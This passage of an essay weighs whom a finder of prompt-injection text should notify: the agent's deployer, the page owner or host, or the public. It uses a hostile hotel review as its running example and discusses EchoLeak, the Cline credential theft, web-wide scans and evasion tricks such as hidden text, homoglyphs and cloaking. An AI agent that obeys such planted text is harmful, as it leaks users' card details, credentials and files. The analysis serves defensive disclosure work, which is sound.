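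The case supports Thacker on where the weakness lies, but it makes "the deployer" harder to identify. Anthropic supplied the application and the model, GitHub supplied the connector, and the user connected them and granted the access. If the deployer is whoever chose the tools and permissions, then it was an individual programmer who may never have heard of prompt injection. The developer Arora, in *Exfil through an approved tool*, found no CVE record for the case, so security scanners had no entry they could use to alert users who missed the news coverage.

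### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

Governments have begun to tell companies how to run agents. In spring 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued joint guidance. The US National Security Agency released it on 30 April, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, partners release agentic AI guidance*, and CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber security agency, announced it on 1 May.

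The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is guidance for government, critical infrastructure and industry, with separate advice for developers, vendors and operators of agents. It advises developers to build in points where a person can step in, give each agent its own verifiable identity and train agents against hostile inputs. It advises vendors and operators to expand an agent's access gradually, monitor what it does, and require human approval for actions that would be costly or hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval and never leave that decision to the agent.

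Most of this advice is about permissions, oversight and system design, so it fits Thacker's argument well. But the agencies divide the work among several parties, and their advice on training also concerns the model developer.

They also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. A booking company that followed this strictly would not let its agent handle card details. The guidance is general advice with no penalties, and a company that sells automated booking has an obvious reason to ignore that part of it.

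### Companies that can't make the repair

Much of the agencies' advice assumes a large security team. They recommend, for example, cryptographic proof that an agent is running unmodified code, exercises in which staff attack their own agents, and several independent monitoring systems. A travel company with twelve employees is unlikely to manage any of these. If it rents a finished agent from a vendor, it may not even be able to see the agent's tool calls, let alone change its permissions.

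EchoLeak shows how little a customer may be able to do. Ravia knew of no administrator setting or user behaviour that could have prevented the attack. The flaw's public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, tags the product as existing only as a hosted service, so customers had no copy to patch. Thousands of businesses ran Copilot in the everyday sense, but only Microsoft could repair it. It therefore makes most sense to give the duty to fix an agent to the company that controls its tools and permissions, which may not be the company whose name the traveller sees.

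Telling one deployer also does little for the others. Aim withheld its research until Microsoft had finished the repair, and Gruss hoped that publication would then alert other vendors with similar weaknesses. During those five months, a company with the same weakness in its own assistant would have had no warning from Aim's report. Even after publication, each deployer has to repair its own product.

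A related worry is that vendors will use this view to avoid responsibility. In April 2026 a security company executive made that complaint in Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*. The company's researchers had reported flaws in several AI tools over six to eight months, and vendors almost always replied, "It's not our problem." The executive said the vendors accepted responsibility for the model but treated prompt injection, browser weaknesses and user error as out of scope.

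The complaint is hard to check because the article names no vendors and reproduces no correspondence. Its author also has a commercial interest, since security companies gain when businesses worry about gaps that AI vendors leave open. If the account is accurate, those vendors accepted Thacker's argument that injection isn't a flaw in the model, but didn't accept that they had to fix what their products let the model do.

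The executive proposes dividing responsibility as cloud computing does, where the provider secures the machines and the customer secures its own data and settings. For a finished chatbot, the vendor would be responsible for the product, and the customer for access and the data it enters. For tools that accept plug-ins, the vendor would have to enforce permissions and isolation, and the customer would have to vet what it installs. An organisation that builds its own agent on someone else's model would be responsible for the design and for where data can flow.

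This would give the booking company much the same duties as Thacker does, and it would have given both sides something to do in the GitHub case. But the comparison with cloud computing is imperfect. A cloud customer who leaves a database open to the public has made a mistake that the provider's hardware didn't cause, whereas when an agent leaks a card number, the model's weakness and the permissions the deployer granted both contribute.

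### When the user turns off the prompts

Responsibility can also pass from the company to the individual user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto-accept-edits mode in which it changes files without asking each time. The 7 May 2026 version of Anthropic's bug bounty policy notes that in this mode Claude Code can modify every file in its working folder, and that other software on the machine may then run some of those files. The policy makes this "the responsibility of the user" who turned the mode on, and doesn't count it as a vulnerability in Claude Code.

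The rule is defensible. The user chose the mode, benefits from the faster work and knows better than Anthropic what else is on the machine. A cautious user can run the agent in an isolated copy of a project, where a bad edit does little harm. Anthropic also doesn't disclaim every permission problem. In the same policy, it welcomes reports of ways to bypass the permission prompt shown before Claude Code runs a command, and describes a project under way to fix them more broadly.

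Whether the rule is fair depends partly on what the user understood. Someone who accepts automatic edits may expect some bad code that they can review later, but may not realise that another program could run an edited file before they have looked at it. The rule would be much easier to defend if a warning explained this when the user switched on the mode than if the explanation were a sentence in a policy written for security researchers.

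The vendor's responsibility also depends on whether the safer setting is usable. Suppose a programmer gets 200 approval requests a day and one in 10,000 is hostile. The programmer would see a hostile request about once every 50 working days, after approving roughly 10,000 others, and hardly anyone would still be reading carefully by then. If most users turn off the prompts because there are too many, the vendor can foresee that and could ask less often, for example only about edits to files that other software might run.

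A user who turns off permission prompts hasn't agreed to every other flaw in the product. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security found a way for another browser extension to hijack Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browsing agent, and make it read the user's email. The agent started certain built-in tasks in response to a click without checking that the click was real. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity by default and critical if the user had chosen "Act without asking". That choice made the attack worse, but only Anthropic could add the missing check.

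The auto-accept rule is therefore fairest when the mode is off by default, the user was clearly warned, and the damage stays on the user's own machine. It is much less fair when the agent handles other people's data, because a programmer who can accept a risk to a personal project can't accept one on behalf of an employer's customers, who never saw the setting.

### Reporting the hotel review to the booking company

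Under this view, someone who finds the hostile review should write to the booking company. Its name is on the product, so it is easier to identify than the maker of the agent's model. Following Thacker's advice, the finder would title the report something like "agent sends card details to outside addresses without asking" and mention prompt injection only in the explanation. If the browsing tool passed on text that the page never displayed, the booking company would also tell the tool's maker.

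The report is harder to write if the finder has seen only the page. Any number of travel agents might read the review, and the finder can't tell which ones hold card details or can send them out. The finder would have to write to every company that offers such an agent or test each product.

Once the booking company knows about the leak, it can help the traveller, because its records should show that its agent opened the page and where the card details went. It can then tell her to cancel the card. It has no need to tell the model developer, since it can make its repairs without retraining the model. It may also prefer that the hotel never learns of the leak, in which case the review would stay up.

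## The view that the page owner and its host should remove it

On this view, whoever finds hijacking content should report it to the page owner, or to the host if the owner can't or won't act. Security teams already handle phishing pages and malware in much the same way. The hotel could delete the hostile review in a minute or two, and nobody would have to train a model or release new software. Every agent that opened the page afterwards would be safe from that text, even if its makers had never heard of the problem.

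Removing hijacking text would help agents with weak defences the most. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to summarise web pages containing real hijacking text. When they received the page as plain text, the smallest models followed the hijacking text in 8% of trials, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the larger ones. A small company with a cheap model may never repair its agent as thoroughly as Microsoft repaired Copilot, but deleting the text protects its customers just as well.

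### Four kinds of content owner

Whom to tell depends on how the text got onto the page.

Some pages belong to the attacker. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, describes a page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments. Its code contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve the scam. Unit 42 knew of no case where this had worked on a real ad checker. The security company Zscaler found two more campaigns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One site was disguised as software documentation and the other as a cryptocurrency service, and the attackers pushed both up the search rankings so that agents would find them.

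When the attacker owns the site, writing to the owner warns them, and they can move the text to a new address before anyone has investigated. The finder should report the page to the host and the domain registrar instead. Payment companies can also help, because several pages Unit 42 found directed agents to Stripe or PayPal links. Closing the account behind a link stops payments through it, however many copies of the page exist.

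When an intruder has added the text to a hacked site, the owner is a victim and usually doesn't know. Unit 42 doesn't describe a confirmed case of hijacking text being added this way. Khodayari and colleagues have no category for it, so some of the text they attribute to site operators may be the work of intruders. Criminals have used hacked sites to spread malware for years, though. In December 2014, the people behind Asprox, a network of infected computers, were breaking into ordinary websites to offer malicious downloads, one disguised as a Pizza Hut coupon. Whoever finds a hacked site should tell both the host and the owner, who has to fix the security flaw. The host is the safer first contact, because an intruder who controls the site may also be able to read its email.

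A platform carries text that its users wrote. The hotel's review page is a small platform, and job boards are a common larger kind. Khodayari and colleagues found job adverts that tell any AI writing an application to include a phrase that reveals an AI wrote it. Whoever finds such text should tell the platform's moderators, who can delete the post, suspend the account and search for copies. The moderators should save the post and the account details first, because the person who posted the text will probably notice the deletion.

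Other owners plant the text on their own pages. Unit 42 found a Costa Rican spa whose page told AI readers to write only praise, and a personal site that told hiring systems its owner was extremely well qualified. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a site that lures AI readers to a page that never finishes loading, apparently to waste their time. Notifying these owners achieves nothing, because they wrote the text. A finder can ask them to take it down, but an owner who only wants AI companies to stop copying the site has a fair case for refusing.

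It can be hard to tell whether the page's owner or an attacker planted the text. Unit 42 also found a 3D model site that tried to make visiting agents donate through a payment link. When a finder is unsure and the text would take money, steal data or destroy files, it is safer to write to the host first.

### Scans of the open web

Khodayari and colleagues have published the most detailed count of hijacking text. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of such text. After checking the 27,860 matches, they kept 12,075, which appeared on 9,676 pages (about eight in every million) at 285 sites. Results from two search services, Censys and Shodan, brought the total to 15,387 texts at 2,042 sites.

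About 81% of the texts in the Common Crawl scan came from site operators. Another 18% came from people who supply a platform's main content, such as employers posting jobs. Comments and similar contributions from visitors, the category closest to the hotel review, made up 1.8% of the texts but appeared on 81 of the 285 sites.

Most of the texts were a nuisance at worst. Many owners wanted to feed scrapers nonsense, claim copyright or catch bots filling in forms. Only 13 of the 15,387 texts were written to steal data, and 157 to make an agent run a damaging command. Those texts were on at most 34 sites, so one person could have written to all the owners in a day. The true number is probably higher, because a search for known phrases misses more carefully worded attacks and sites that show the text only to AI agents.

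Google also searched Common Crawl, used its AI model Gemini to sort the matches, and had people check the results. Google gives no total, but the number of texts it classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google saw few attempts at data theft and little sign of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

Unit 42 used its own monitoring data instead. It describes 12 cases besides the fake advert, including two pages designed to make agents send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Commands to destroy data made up 14.2% of what it detected, a far larger share than in the Common Crawl count. The two figures could both be right, since they come from different data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reported that another security company, Forcepoint, found ten more texts in April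 2026 aimed at fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys.

When Google searched for hijacking text, most of its first matches were harmless, typically research papers and articles that quote such text to explain it. Khodayari and colleagues rejected more than half of their Common Crawl matches. A finder who ran a similar search and sent a removal request for every match would trouble many owners of harmless pages.

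Khodayari and colleagues, Google and Unit 42 do not report telling the page owners. Khodayari and colleagues sent the texts to model developers and companies that make defences. They published the texts without the web addresses, partly to spare site owners unwanted attention. They wrote that "the ultimate responsibility lies with agent developers", so they would probably disagree that removal should come first.

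Unit 42 published the addresses and shared its findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members use such information to protect their customers. Security products can then block a page without waiting for its owner to act. But Unit 42's list includes both the scam sites and a personal blog that tries to make AI readers repeat a word five million times. A company that blocked everything on the list would also keep people from reading the blog.

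Hijacking text tends to stay up. Khodayari and colleagues looked for year-old archived copies of the Common Crawl pages, and about 66% of the copies they found already contained hijacking text. Many owners presumably wanted it there, but some of the others might have removed it if someone had told them.

### Do owners act when someone tells them?

The closest evidence comes from studies of hacked and vulnerable websites between 2014 and 2016, which predate today's AI agents. *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016) used Google's records to follow 760,935 incidents in which attackers took over a website. Google warned people about these sites in search results and, if a site was spreading malware, in the browser. It also directly messaged some owners who had registered with Search Console, its service for people who run websites.

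The direct messages seem to have helped a great deal. Among sites spreading malware, 82.4% recovered when the owner got a direct message, compared with 54.6% when there were browser and search warnings and an email to the domain's registered contact. Among owners who later asked Google to recheck their site, the median cleanup time was three days with a direct message and eight days without one. Overall, Li and colleagues found that direct contact shortened infections by at least 62%.

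The study had no true control group, because Google gave some kind of warning about every site. Owners who register with Search Console may also be more capable than others. That probably explains only a little of the difference, since registered owners who got no message cleaned up only slightly more often than unregistered ones.

Unlike an ordinary finder, Google had a working email address for the registered owners and could keep warning the site's visitors until the owner acted. In *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016) had neither advantage when they tried to report security flaws in 35,832 websites that were vulnerable but not necessarily hacked. For some sites they wrote to standard addresses such as "webmaster" or to the domain's registered contact. For others they asked the hosting company or a coordinator, such as a national computer emergency team, to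 pass the report on.

Of the reports, 2,064 (5.8%) got through. When an owner read one, the chance of a repair was about 40%. These figures suggest that roughly one report in 43 led to a repair. Hosting companies were easier to reach than owners but often did nothing. The five largest were responsible for 2,082 of the sites and opened no reports. Ten of the 18 national emergency teams that replied also never opened one.

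The messages mattered more when owners had no other way to learn of the problem. Many owners of WordPress sites in the study fixed them with or without a message, because they installed routine updates. For previously unknown flaws in popular sites, owners repaired 12.6% of the sites that Stock and colleagues notified them about, but only three of the 185 sites whose owners received no message. Hijacking text is more like the unknown flaws, since a software update won't delete a review that contains it.

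A report from an unknown finder may be as effective as one from a well-known organisation. Cetin, Jhaveri and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the Role of Sender Reputation in Abuse Reporting and Cleanup*, compared senders using sites infected with Asprox malware. They randomly assigned each site to receive reports from an unknown individual's Gmail account, a university or StopBadware, an established anti-malware group, or to receive none. In the larger of two trials, 44% to 49% of sites in each reported group were clean after 16 days, compared with 26% of unreported sites. The differences between senders were small enough to be chance. In the smaller trial, StopBadware did best, with 81% of sites clean, but each group had only about 20 sites and the result wasn't statistically significant.

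Cetin and colleagues sent each report to both the site's owner and its host. Of the 240 emails to owners, 173 bounced, mostly because the standard address for reporting abuse didn't exist. Only one email to a host bounced. A finder who can't reach an owner can therefore probably get a message to the host, though Stock and colleagues' results suggest the host may not read it.

A page owner may also take a report of hijacking text for a scam, because the text usually can't be seen by opening the page. About 87% of the texts that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible to an ordinary visitor, and many were in technical data that the browser never displays. The finder should therefore say exactly where in the page's code the text is and how to see it.

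According to *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025), researchers still have not agreed on a best practice for notifying large numbers of website owners. Spam seems to be part of the reason, judging by the title of a study by Hennig, Veit and colleagues (2026), *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*.

Owners might respond better or worse to reports of hijacking text than to reports of hacked sites. Deleting a review is far easier than cleaning a hacked server. But a site that spreads malware loses visitors when browsers block it, whereas the hotel would notice no loss if the review stayed up.

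### Notices under the Digital Services Act

In the European Union, anyone who finds specific content they consider illegal can send its host a formal notice. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires hosts to accept these notices electronically and make the process easy to find and use. The notice should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact web address. Senders normally give their name and email address and confirm that they are reporting in good faith.

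The host must confirm receipt, decide promptly and carefully, and tell the sender the result. It can leave the content up, but the Act generally protects hosts from liability for illegal content only while they don't know about it, or if they remove it quickly once they do. A host is treated as knowing if the notice would let a careful host see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination.

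The Act doesn't mention hijacking text. It defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or member state law, either in itself or in relation to an activity, so the purpose of the text matters. The hotel review is part of an attempt to steal card details, so laws against fraud and computer crime probably cover it. Text telling AI systems not to copy a website is almost certainly legal. The spa's request for praise is harder to classify. It might be a misleading commercial practice, but a host would probably need a lawyer to decide, and the Act doesn't require hosts to consult one for every notice.

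A finder who wants the review removed should therefore describe it as attempted card theft and explain how the theft works. A host that has never heard of prompt injection may not recognise a crime in a few sentences addressed to an AI. The host may also be able to remove the text under its own terms of service without deciding whether it is illegal.

The Act can also alert the attacker. Article 17 generally requires a host that removes content to tell the person who posted it why, if the host has that person's contact details. The stranger who wrote the hotel review may learn of the removal that way, so anyone who wants to trace the account should save the evidence beforehand.

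### Agent-skill marketplaces

A skill is a package of instructions, often with some code, that a user installs to give an agent a new ability. Malicious skills are relatively easy to remove from a marketplace because the operator controls every listing and can suspend the account behind a bad one. In early 2026, security researchers found hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. OpenClaw responded by scanning skills with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, and blocking downloads of those flagged as malicious.

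Hijacking text is harder to recognise in a skill than in a hotel review because a skill, unlike a review, consists largely of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow. A scanner built to find malicious code may miss a plain English sentence that tells the agent to send the user's files to a stranger.

Taking down a listing also doesn't uninstall the copies people already have. The operator would have to warn those users or disable the skill remotely, which it may not be able to do. A website doesn't have this problem, because an agent that opens the hotel's page gets the current version.

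### Copies reappear

The main objection to relying on removal is that an attacker can post the text again, and the agent will be just as likely to obey it. If the stranger has posted 50 versions of the review, deleting one barely helps. Over 12% of the hacked sites that Li and colleagues studied were hacked again within 30 days, often because the owner had cleaned up the damage without fixing the vulnerability.

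Copying is already common. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the texts in their collection. One template was on 1,018 sites. If a finder wrote to the owners of all those sites and they responded like the owners Stock and colleagues contacted, about 24 would remove it. Another template was on 540 pages of one site, so a cooperative owner could have removed every copy.

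Attackers can also make a report hard to confirm, for example by showing the text to AI agents and a clean page to everyone else. The operators of Asprox did something similar with malware. In Cetin and colleagues' second trial, infected pages showed an error message to anyone who opened the malicious file directly. Owners and hosts cleaned up fewer sites than in the first trial, which Cetin and colleagues attribute to the infections being harder to find. Removal also does little against attacks like EchoLeak, where the text arrived in a private email that no outsider could have reported in time.

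Requiring the hotel to remove the review may also be unfair, because the hotel didn't build the agent, earns nothing from its model and may never have agreed to let AI systems read its page. Asking millions of website owners to keep their pages safe for agents would shift work from a few AI companies to people who know much less about the problem. But the hotel already has reason to delete reviews that contain scams aimed at human guests, and this one would expose a guest's card details.

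Even so, removal can prevent a lot of harm while others work on the agents. If ten agents a day open the hotel's page, they will read the review 3,650 times in a year, but only 20 times if the hotel deletes it after two days. The attacker can post it again, but that takes more work and may require a new account. Preventing those readings is a good reason to report the page as well as the agent. The booking company still has to make its own repairs, and product law determines whether it is liable for the leak.

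### Reporting the hotel review to the hotel

A finder who has seen only the page can act on this view much more easily than on the others. The finder doesn't need to know which company's agent read the review or which model it ran on, and already has everything the hotel needs to locate and delete the passage. Nothing suggests that the hotel wrote the review, so contacting it is unlikely to alert the attacker.

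A small hotel like the one in Porto may mistake the message for spam, so whoever finds the content should write to the website's host at the same time. If the host operates in the EU, it must have a way to receive the notice. Once notified, the host can check its other sites for copies of the content.

Before anyone deletes the review, the hotel should save a copy of it and the details of the account that posted it. The host should keep its visitor logs. Some agents identify themselves when they open a page, so the logs may show which companies' agents read the text. Without those records, the booking company would find it harder to work out which of its customers were at risk.

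The traveller has booked a room at the hotel, so the hotel has her name and could warn her. But the finder knows only that the review is written to steal card details, and the hotel can't tell that hers have already been stolen. It may delete the review without warning her. Meanwhile, the booking company, which nobody has told, keeps sending the same agent to read other hotels' reviews.

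## The view that findings should be published at once

A finder who publishes the hostile hotel review doesn't have to work out whose agents might read it. The booking company, its competitors, the model developers and the hotel could all learn about it on the same day. Michael Bargury, a security researcher who demonstrates attacks on companies' AI agents, argues for this kind of openness in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025).

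He objects to vendors who ask researchers to report every successful injection privately, as if sharing one were irresponsible. He argues that private reporting helps when a vendor can fix the flaw, but that no vendor can fix prompt injection. A vendor can block one text, but another will then work, often the same day. The patch leaves users hardly any safer, and defenders who hear that the problem is "fixed" stop worrying about a risk that comes with the product.

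Bargury regards that risk as a design choice. An attacker who takes control of an agent can make it do anything it can do for its user, and the vendor decides how much power to give the agent. Customers can't judge that decision without vivid examples of what can go wrong, and vendors have little reason to hold back risky features unless the public is watching.

He would therefore treat hijacking text like malware. Any general-purpose computer can run harmful programs, so researchers don't privately report each new one to Microsoft or Apple. They publicly share the program, "or rather its hash" (a short fingerprint calculated from the file), as soon as possible.

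Models have improved since April 2025, and nobody got the secret out of the email agent in the 6,000-attempt challenge described earlier. "Often the same day" is therefore probably out of date for the best-defended products, though it may still be about right for many others. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* cites an analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable, and attacks tailored to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time.

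### What Bargury would still report privately

Bargury does want private reports about "the agent's architecture". Vendors can take a risk without realising it, and they can fix a design mistake.

The essay gives no examples, but posts on his blog from that summer, including *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025), suggest what such a report would contain. The posts distinguish soft boundaries, such as a model's training, from hard ones enforced by ordinary software, much as Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic from deterministic defences. His team found that in Microsoft Copilot, the results of a company document search could trigger a new action, such as a web search. Microsoft could have given the document search to a component that couldn't start web searches. By his argument, a finder would report the missing hard boundary privately, but publish a sentence that only gets the model to cross a soft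 one.

Many findings include both attack wording and a software flaw. In EchoLeak, the email's wording got past a classifier, and a flawed rule about images let the data out. Publishing the wording in January 2025, while Microsoft was still fixing the rule, would have given attackers part of a working method.

Bargury is more cautious in practice than his title suggests. He reported attacks on ChatGPT, Copilot Studio and several other products to the vendors before publishing them in August 2025. He listed two as fixed, which he explained in brackets as "injection we used no longer works".

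### Bugtraq and full disclosure

Software researchers had the same argument in the 1990s. People who found a flaw usually told the vendor or CERT (now CERT/CC), which published the details only when a fix was ready. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) recalls in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* that vendors therefore had no reason to hurry. Many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish.

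Members of the full-disclosure movement believed that publishing flaws was the best way to get them fixed. Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin started on 5 November 1993, became a centre of the movement. Anyone could post a flaw there in full. Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* contrasts the list with CERT's vague advisories. In the first archived exchange, a hacker posted about a recent CERT advisory, and a University of Florida mathematician thanked him, saying this was exactly the information he wanted.

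Schneier defended the movement with an idea he called the window of exposure. The danger from a flaw rises as more people learn of it, and jumps when someone writes a tool that lets unskilled attackers exploit the flaw. The danger falls after a patch is released, though never to zero, because many people don't install patches. The aim is to make the total danger over time as small as possible.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flaw kept secret poses 1 unit of danger a month for two years, or 24 in total. Publishing it raises the danger to 5 for one month, after which a patch cuts it to 0.5. The total is then 5 + (23 × 0.5) = 16.5, so publishing is better. But if no patch ever comes and nobody takes precautions, the danger stays at 5 a month and the total is 120.

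Bargury thinks there won't be a patch, so his case can't rely on one. It depends on customers responding to what they read, for example by removing an agent's access to email, and on vendors changing their designs.

Schneier also insisted on details, because vendors dismissed vague warnings as "theoretical" and only demonstration code could show whether a patch worked. But he wanted finders to give vendors a few weeks' notice, and he opposed handing out easy-to-use attack tools. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, if they were hard to fix and could cause serious harm. This exception is a problem for Bargury, who wants openness where there is no fix. It might cover an agent that runs a company's payments, though not one that recommends hotels.

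### Why many finders began to wait

In 2001 several computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, did a great deal of damage. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, pointed out in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) that five of them had exploited flaws for which researchers had published step-by-step instructions. Some of the worms reused the published code. Culp argued that administrators could protect their systems with a patch without having the instructions, just as people can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache.

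Levy (2001), Bugtraq's moderator, disagreed about the best-known worm, Code Red, in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil*. Levy noted that Code Red used a more sophisticated method than the published one, and that its author had built on an earlier worm, which exploited a flaw whose details nobody had published. Because those details were secret, few makers of security scanners had updated their products to detect the earlier flaw.

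Two years later David Litchfield discovered that the author of another worm, Slammer, had used his published code as a template. Litchfield (2003) estimated on Bugtraq that this had saved the author "around 20 or so minutes", but for about a week he doubted that he should publish such code. *NGS Researchers to Continue Sharing Code* (Fisher, 2003) reports that hundreds of people emailed to encourage him, and that he argued that executives often took a flaw seriously only when their own administrators demonstrated it with working code.

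Many finders moved to coordinated disclosure because the threat of publication had become enough to make vendors fix flaws. Shostack + Friends Blog's *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006) made this point in reply to Schneier, who largely agreed in a 2007 essay calling full disclosure a "damned good idea". By then finders normally gave vendors a head start, which Schneier thought would work only as long as vendors feared publication. Vendors had also changed. Goerzen and Coleman describe how Microsoft, after years of public embarrassment, made security its highest priority in 2002 and began hiring hackers.

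Under this arrangement, a finder who waits before publishing gets a patch in return. With a hijacking text, waiting may produce only a filter that blocks that text, which is why Bargury thinks the old reasons for waiting don't apply.

### How far hijacking text resembles malware

Bargury is right that blocking samples one by one will never stop all malware or all hijacking text. The comparison between the two is less convincing for fingerprints, because a hash matches only an exact copy. An attacker who can choose between two synonyms at ten places in a text can produce 2^10, or 1,024, versions with different hashes and much the same effect. dogesec, which makes threat-intelligence software, reaches the same conclusion about exact matching. Unit 42 found attackers inserting invisible characters and replacing Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones.

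A shared list of phrases would catch most of the agent-hijacking text now on the web, because many attackers don't bother to reword it. Most of the texts that Khodayari and colleagues collected came from a few dozen templates. The list would miss more careful attacks, since malware authors already change their files to avoid detection and rewording a sentence takes less skill.

Defenders also need a tool that can use the fingerprint. Antivirus software checks files on ordinary computers before they run, but agents have no standard equivalent, so each deployer would have to put a scanner between the browsing tool and the model. The security researcher Thomas Roccia developed a rule system called NOVA that could do part of the scanning. A NOVA rule can combine keywords, a check for similar meaning and a question put to a language model, so it can recognise a reworded attack. But an attacker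 can keep trying until some wording gets through, and a rule may wrongly flag a news article that quotes an attack. dogesec adds that the same words can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another, depending on what the system is allowed to do.

The largest difference from malware is that attackers can reuse a published hijacking text by pasting it into something like a hotel review, whereas they can't run a program from its published hash. Even an article about the text can be dangerous to an agent that reads it. Unit 42 put a notice above its collection of examples asking AI agents not to follow them, but an agent that is easy to hijack might ignore the notice.

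Disesdi Susanna Cox has argued that attack texts are like zero-days, flaws that attackers can use before any patch exists. She says an attacker needs only one published text to start making variants. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, replies that serious attackers can already automate making variants, while defenders who study real attacks can reduce the risk even if they can't remove it. But Miessler says the testers he knows share techniques but withhold the exact texts that worked on their clients.

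Cox has the better argument about the most effective texts. The attacks that beat the most resistant model in the Gray Swan competition often worked on the others too, so publishing them would have given an unskilled attacker something to use against many products. Miessler is surely right that attackers would learn little from a crude template already on a thousand sites. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* raises a newer worry, that published attack techniques can end up in the training data of AI models.

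### The copied text at Cline

In December 2025 the makers of Cline, an open-source coding tool with millions of users, set up an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub, which anyone with an account could file. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains how hijacking text in a report's title could lead to the theft of the credentials Cline used to release its software. Adnan Khan reported this privately on 1 January, tried several more times to reach the company, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline merged a repair about 30 minutes later, according to Bargury's investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026).

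By then someone else had used the attack. Khan had tested it on a public copy of the project. In late January an unknown person filed a bug report with Cline under a title copied from Khan's tests, and stole a release credential. Cline tried to cancel its credentials after Khan's post but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February the intruder used the stolen credential to release a version of Cline that also installed the agent OpenClaw. That version stayed available for about eight hours. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration.

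Publication led Cline to make a repair after five weeks of private messages had failed to. But the intruder seems to have learned the attack from a text that was visible before the repair, as Cox would have predicted. Cline repaired the design by removing the bug-sorting agent and changing its release process, so Khan was right, by Bargury's own test, to begin with a private report.

### Sharing hostile prompts

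Roccia also runs PromptIntel, a database of hostile prompts. dogesec credits him with the term "indicators of prompt compromise". These indicators are modelled on the file hashes and web addresses that security teams already exchange. A record can contain the prompt's text, the harm it causes and a NOVA rule for detecting it.

Some security tools can already use these records. dogesec has published a way to convert them into STIX, a standard format for threat information, and Filigran lists a connector that imports them into other security software. The connector always creates an exact-match indicator and adds a NOVA rule only if the record has one.

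There is less evidence that the records protect anyone, and dogesec gives no example of a shared record stopping an attack. One record that dogesec reproduces, from November 2025, had 95 views and no ratings. dogesec's conversion takes its confidence score from the average rating, so this record would get a score of zero. The record also contains a request for malicious code that a user would type into a chatbot, not text planted for an agent to find.

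### Publishing the warning without the text

Culp described a middle course in 2001, in which the finder or vendor publishes which products a flaw affects, what damage an attacker could do and how users can protect themselves, but not how to exploit the flaw. Richard M. Smith, then chief technology officer of the Privacy Foundation, wanted the same after the Code Red worm.

Supporters of full disclosure distrust warnings that leave out the details, because nobody can check them. Schneier (2006), in *Faux Disclosure*, recommended an essay criticising two researchers for disclosing a flaw without really disclosing it. They had shown a video of themselves taking over an Apple laptop.

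The middle course, announcing a flaw without publishing the attack, suits agents better than it suited laptops. People already know that text can hijack an agent, so they are more likely to believe a warning about a particular product. A company can also act on the warning without seeing the attack text, for example by removing an agent's access to payment cards.

People who build filters or test their own agents need the hijacking text. A finder could give them a harmless version that only makes the agent open a blank page, much like the non-destructive testing tools that Culp approved of. But an attacker could put a harmful instruction back within minutes. The finder could instead share the original with selected defenders, though Levy warned in 2001 that such groups leak and that it is hard to decide who should belong.

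Whether to publish the hijacking text itself should probably depend on where it came from. If it is already on many websites, publishing it helps defenders search for it and gives attackers little new information. If a researcher wrote it in a laboratory and it works against the best models, publishing only a warning is safer.

### Publishing the hotel review

Under Bargury's view, the finder would publish a notice the same day. It would describe a guest review that tries to make booking agents send card details to an outside address, and include the review's text or a hash of it. Other booking companies could then search their agents' records for the review. If the finder had also shown that the booking company's agent could send card details anywhere, the finder would report that design flaw to the company privately.

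Publishing only the hash would keep the text from attackers unless the notice also gave the page's address, since anyone could then open the page and copy the review. Under the middle course, the finder would warn travellers and booking companies at once but withhold the address and the text until the hotel had deleted the review.

The stranger would probably also see the notice and could reword the other copies. The traveller might read it and wonder about her own booking, but she could find out only from the booking company's records that her card details had been stolen.

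## How many parties can be told in confidence

A finder who doesn't want to publish at once has to decide whom to tell in confidence. In the hotel case, the list could include several model developers, every company that runs a booking agent, the makers of their browsing tools, the hotel and its host. Each of them could do something useful with a warning, but might also leak the attack before the others are ready.

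Software companies have faced this choice for years, because many products often share one flawed part.

### Heartbleed, Meltdown and Spectre, and Log4Shell

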